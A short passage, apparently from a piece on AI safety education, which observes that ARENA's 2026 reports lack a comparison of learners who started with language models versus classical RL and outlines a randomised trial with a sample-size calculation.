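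Neither of ARENA's 2026 reports compares people who started with language models with people who started with classical RL. A fair comparison would assign learners randomly to one order or the other, then give everyone the same tasks, such as finding the fault in a GRPO run and explaining a paper on agents. A difference of half a standard deviation in scores would be worthwhile. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 63 people in each group, or nearly five ARENA rounds in total.
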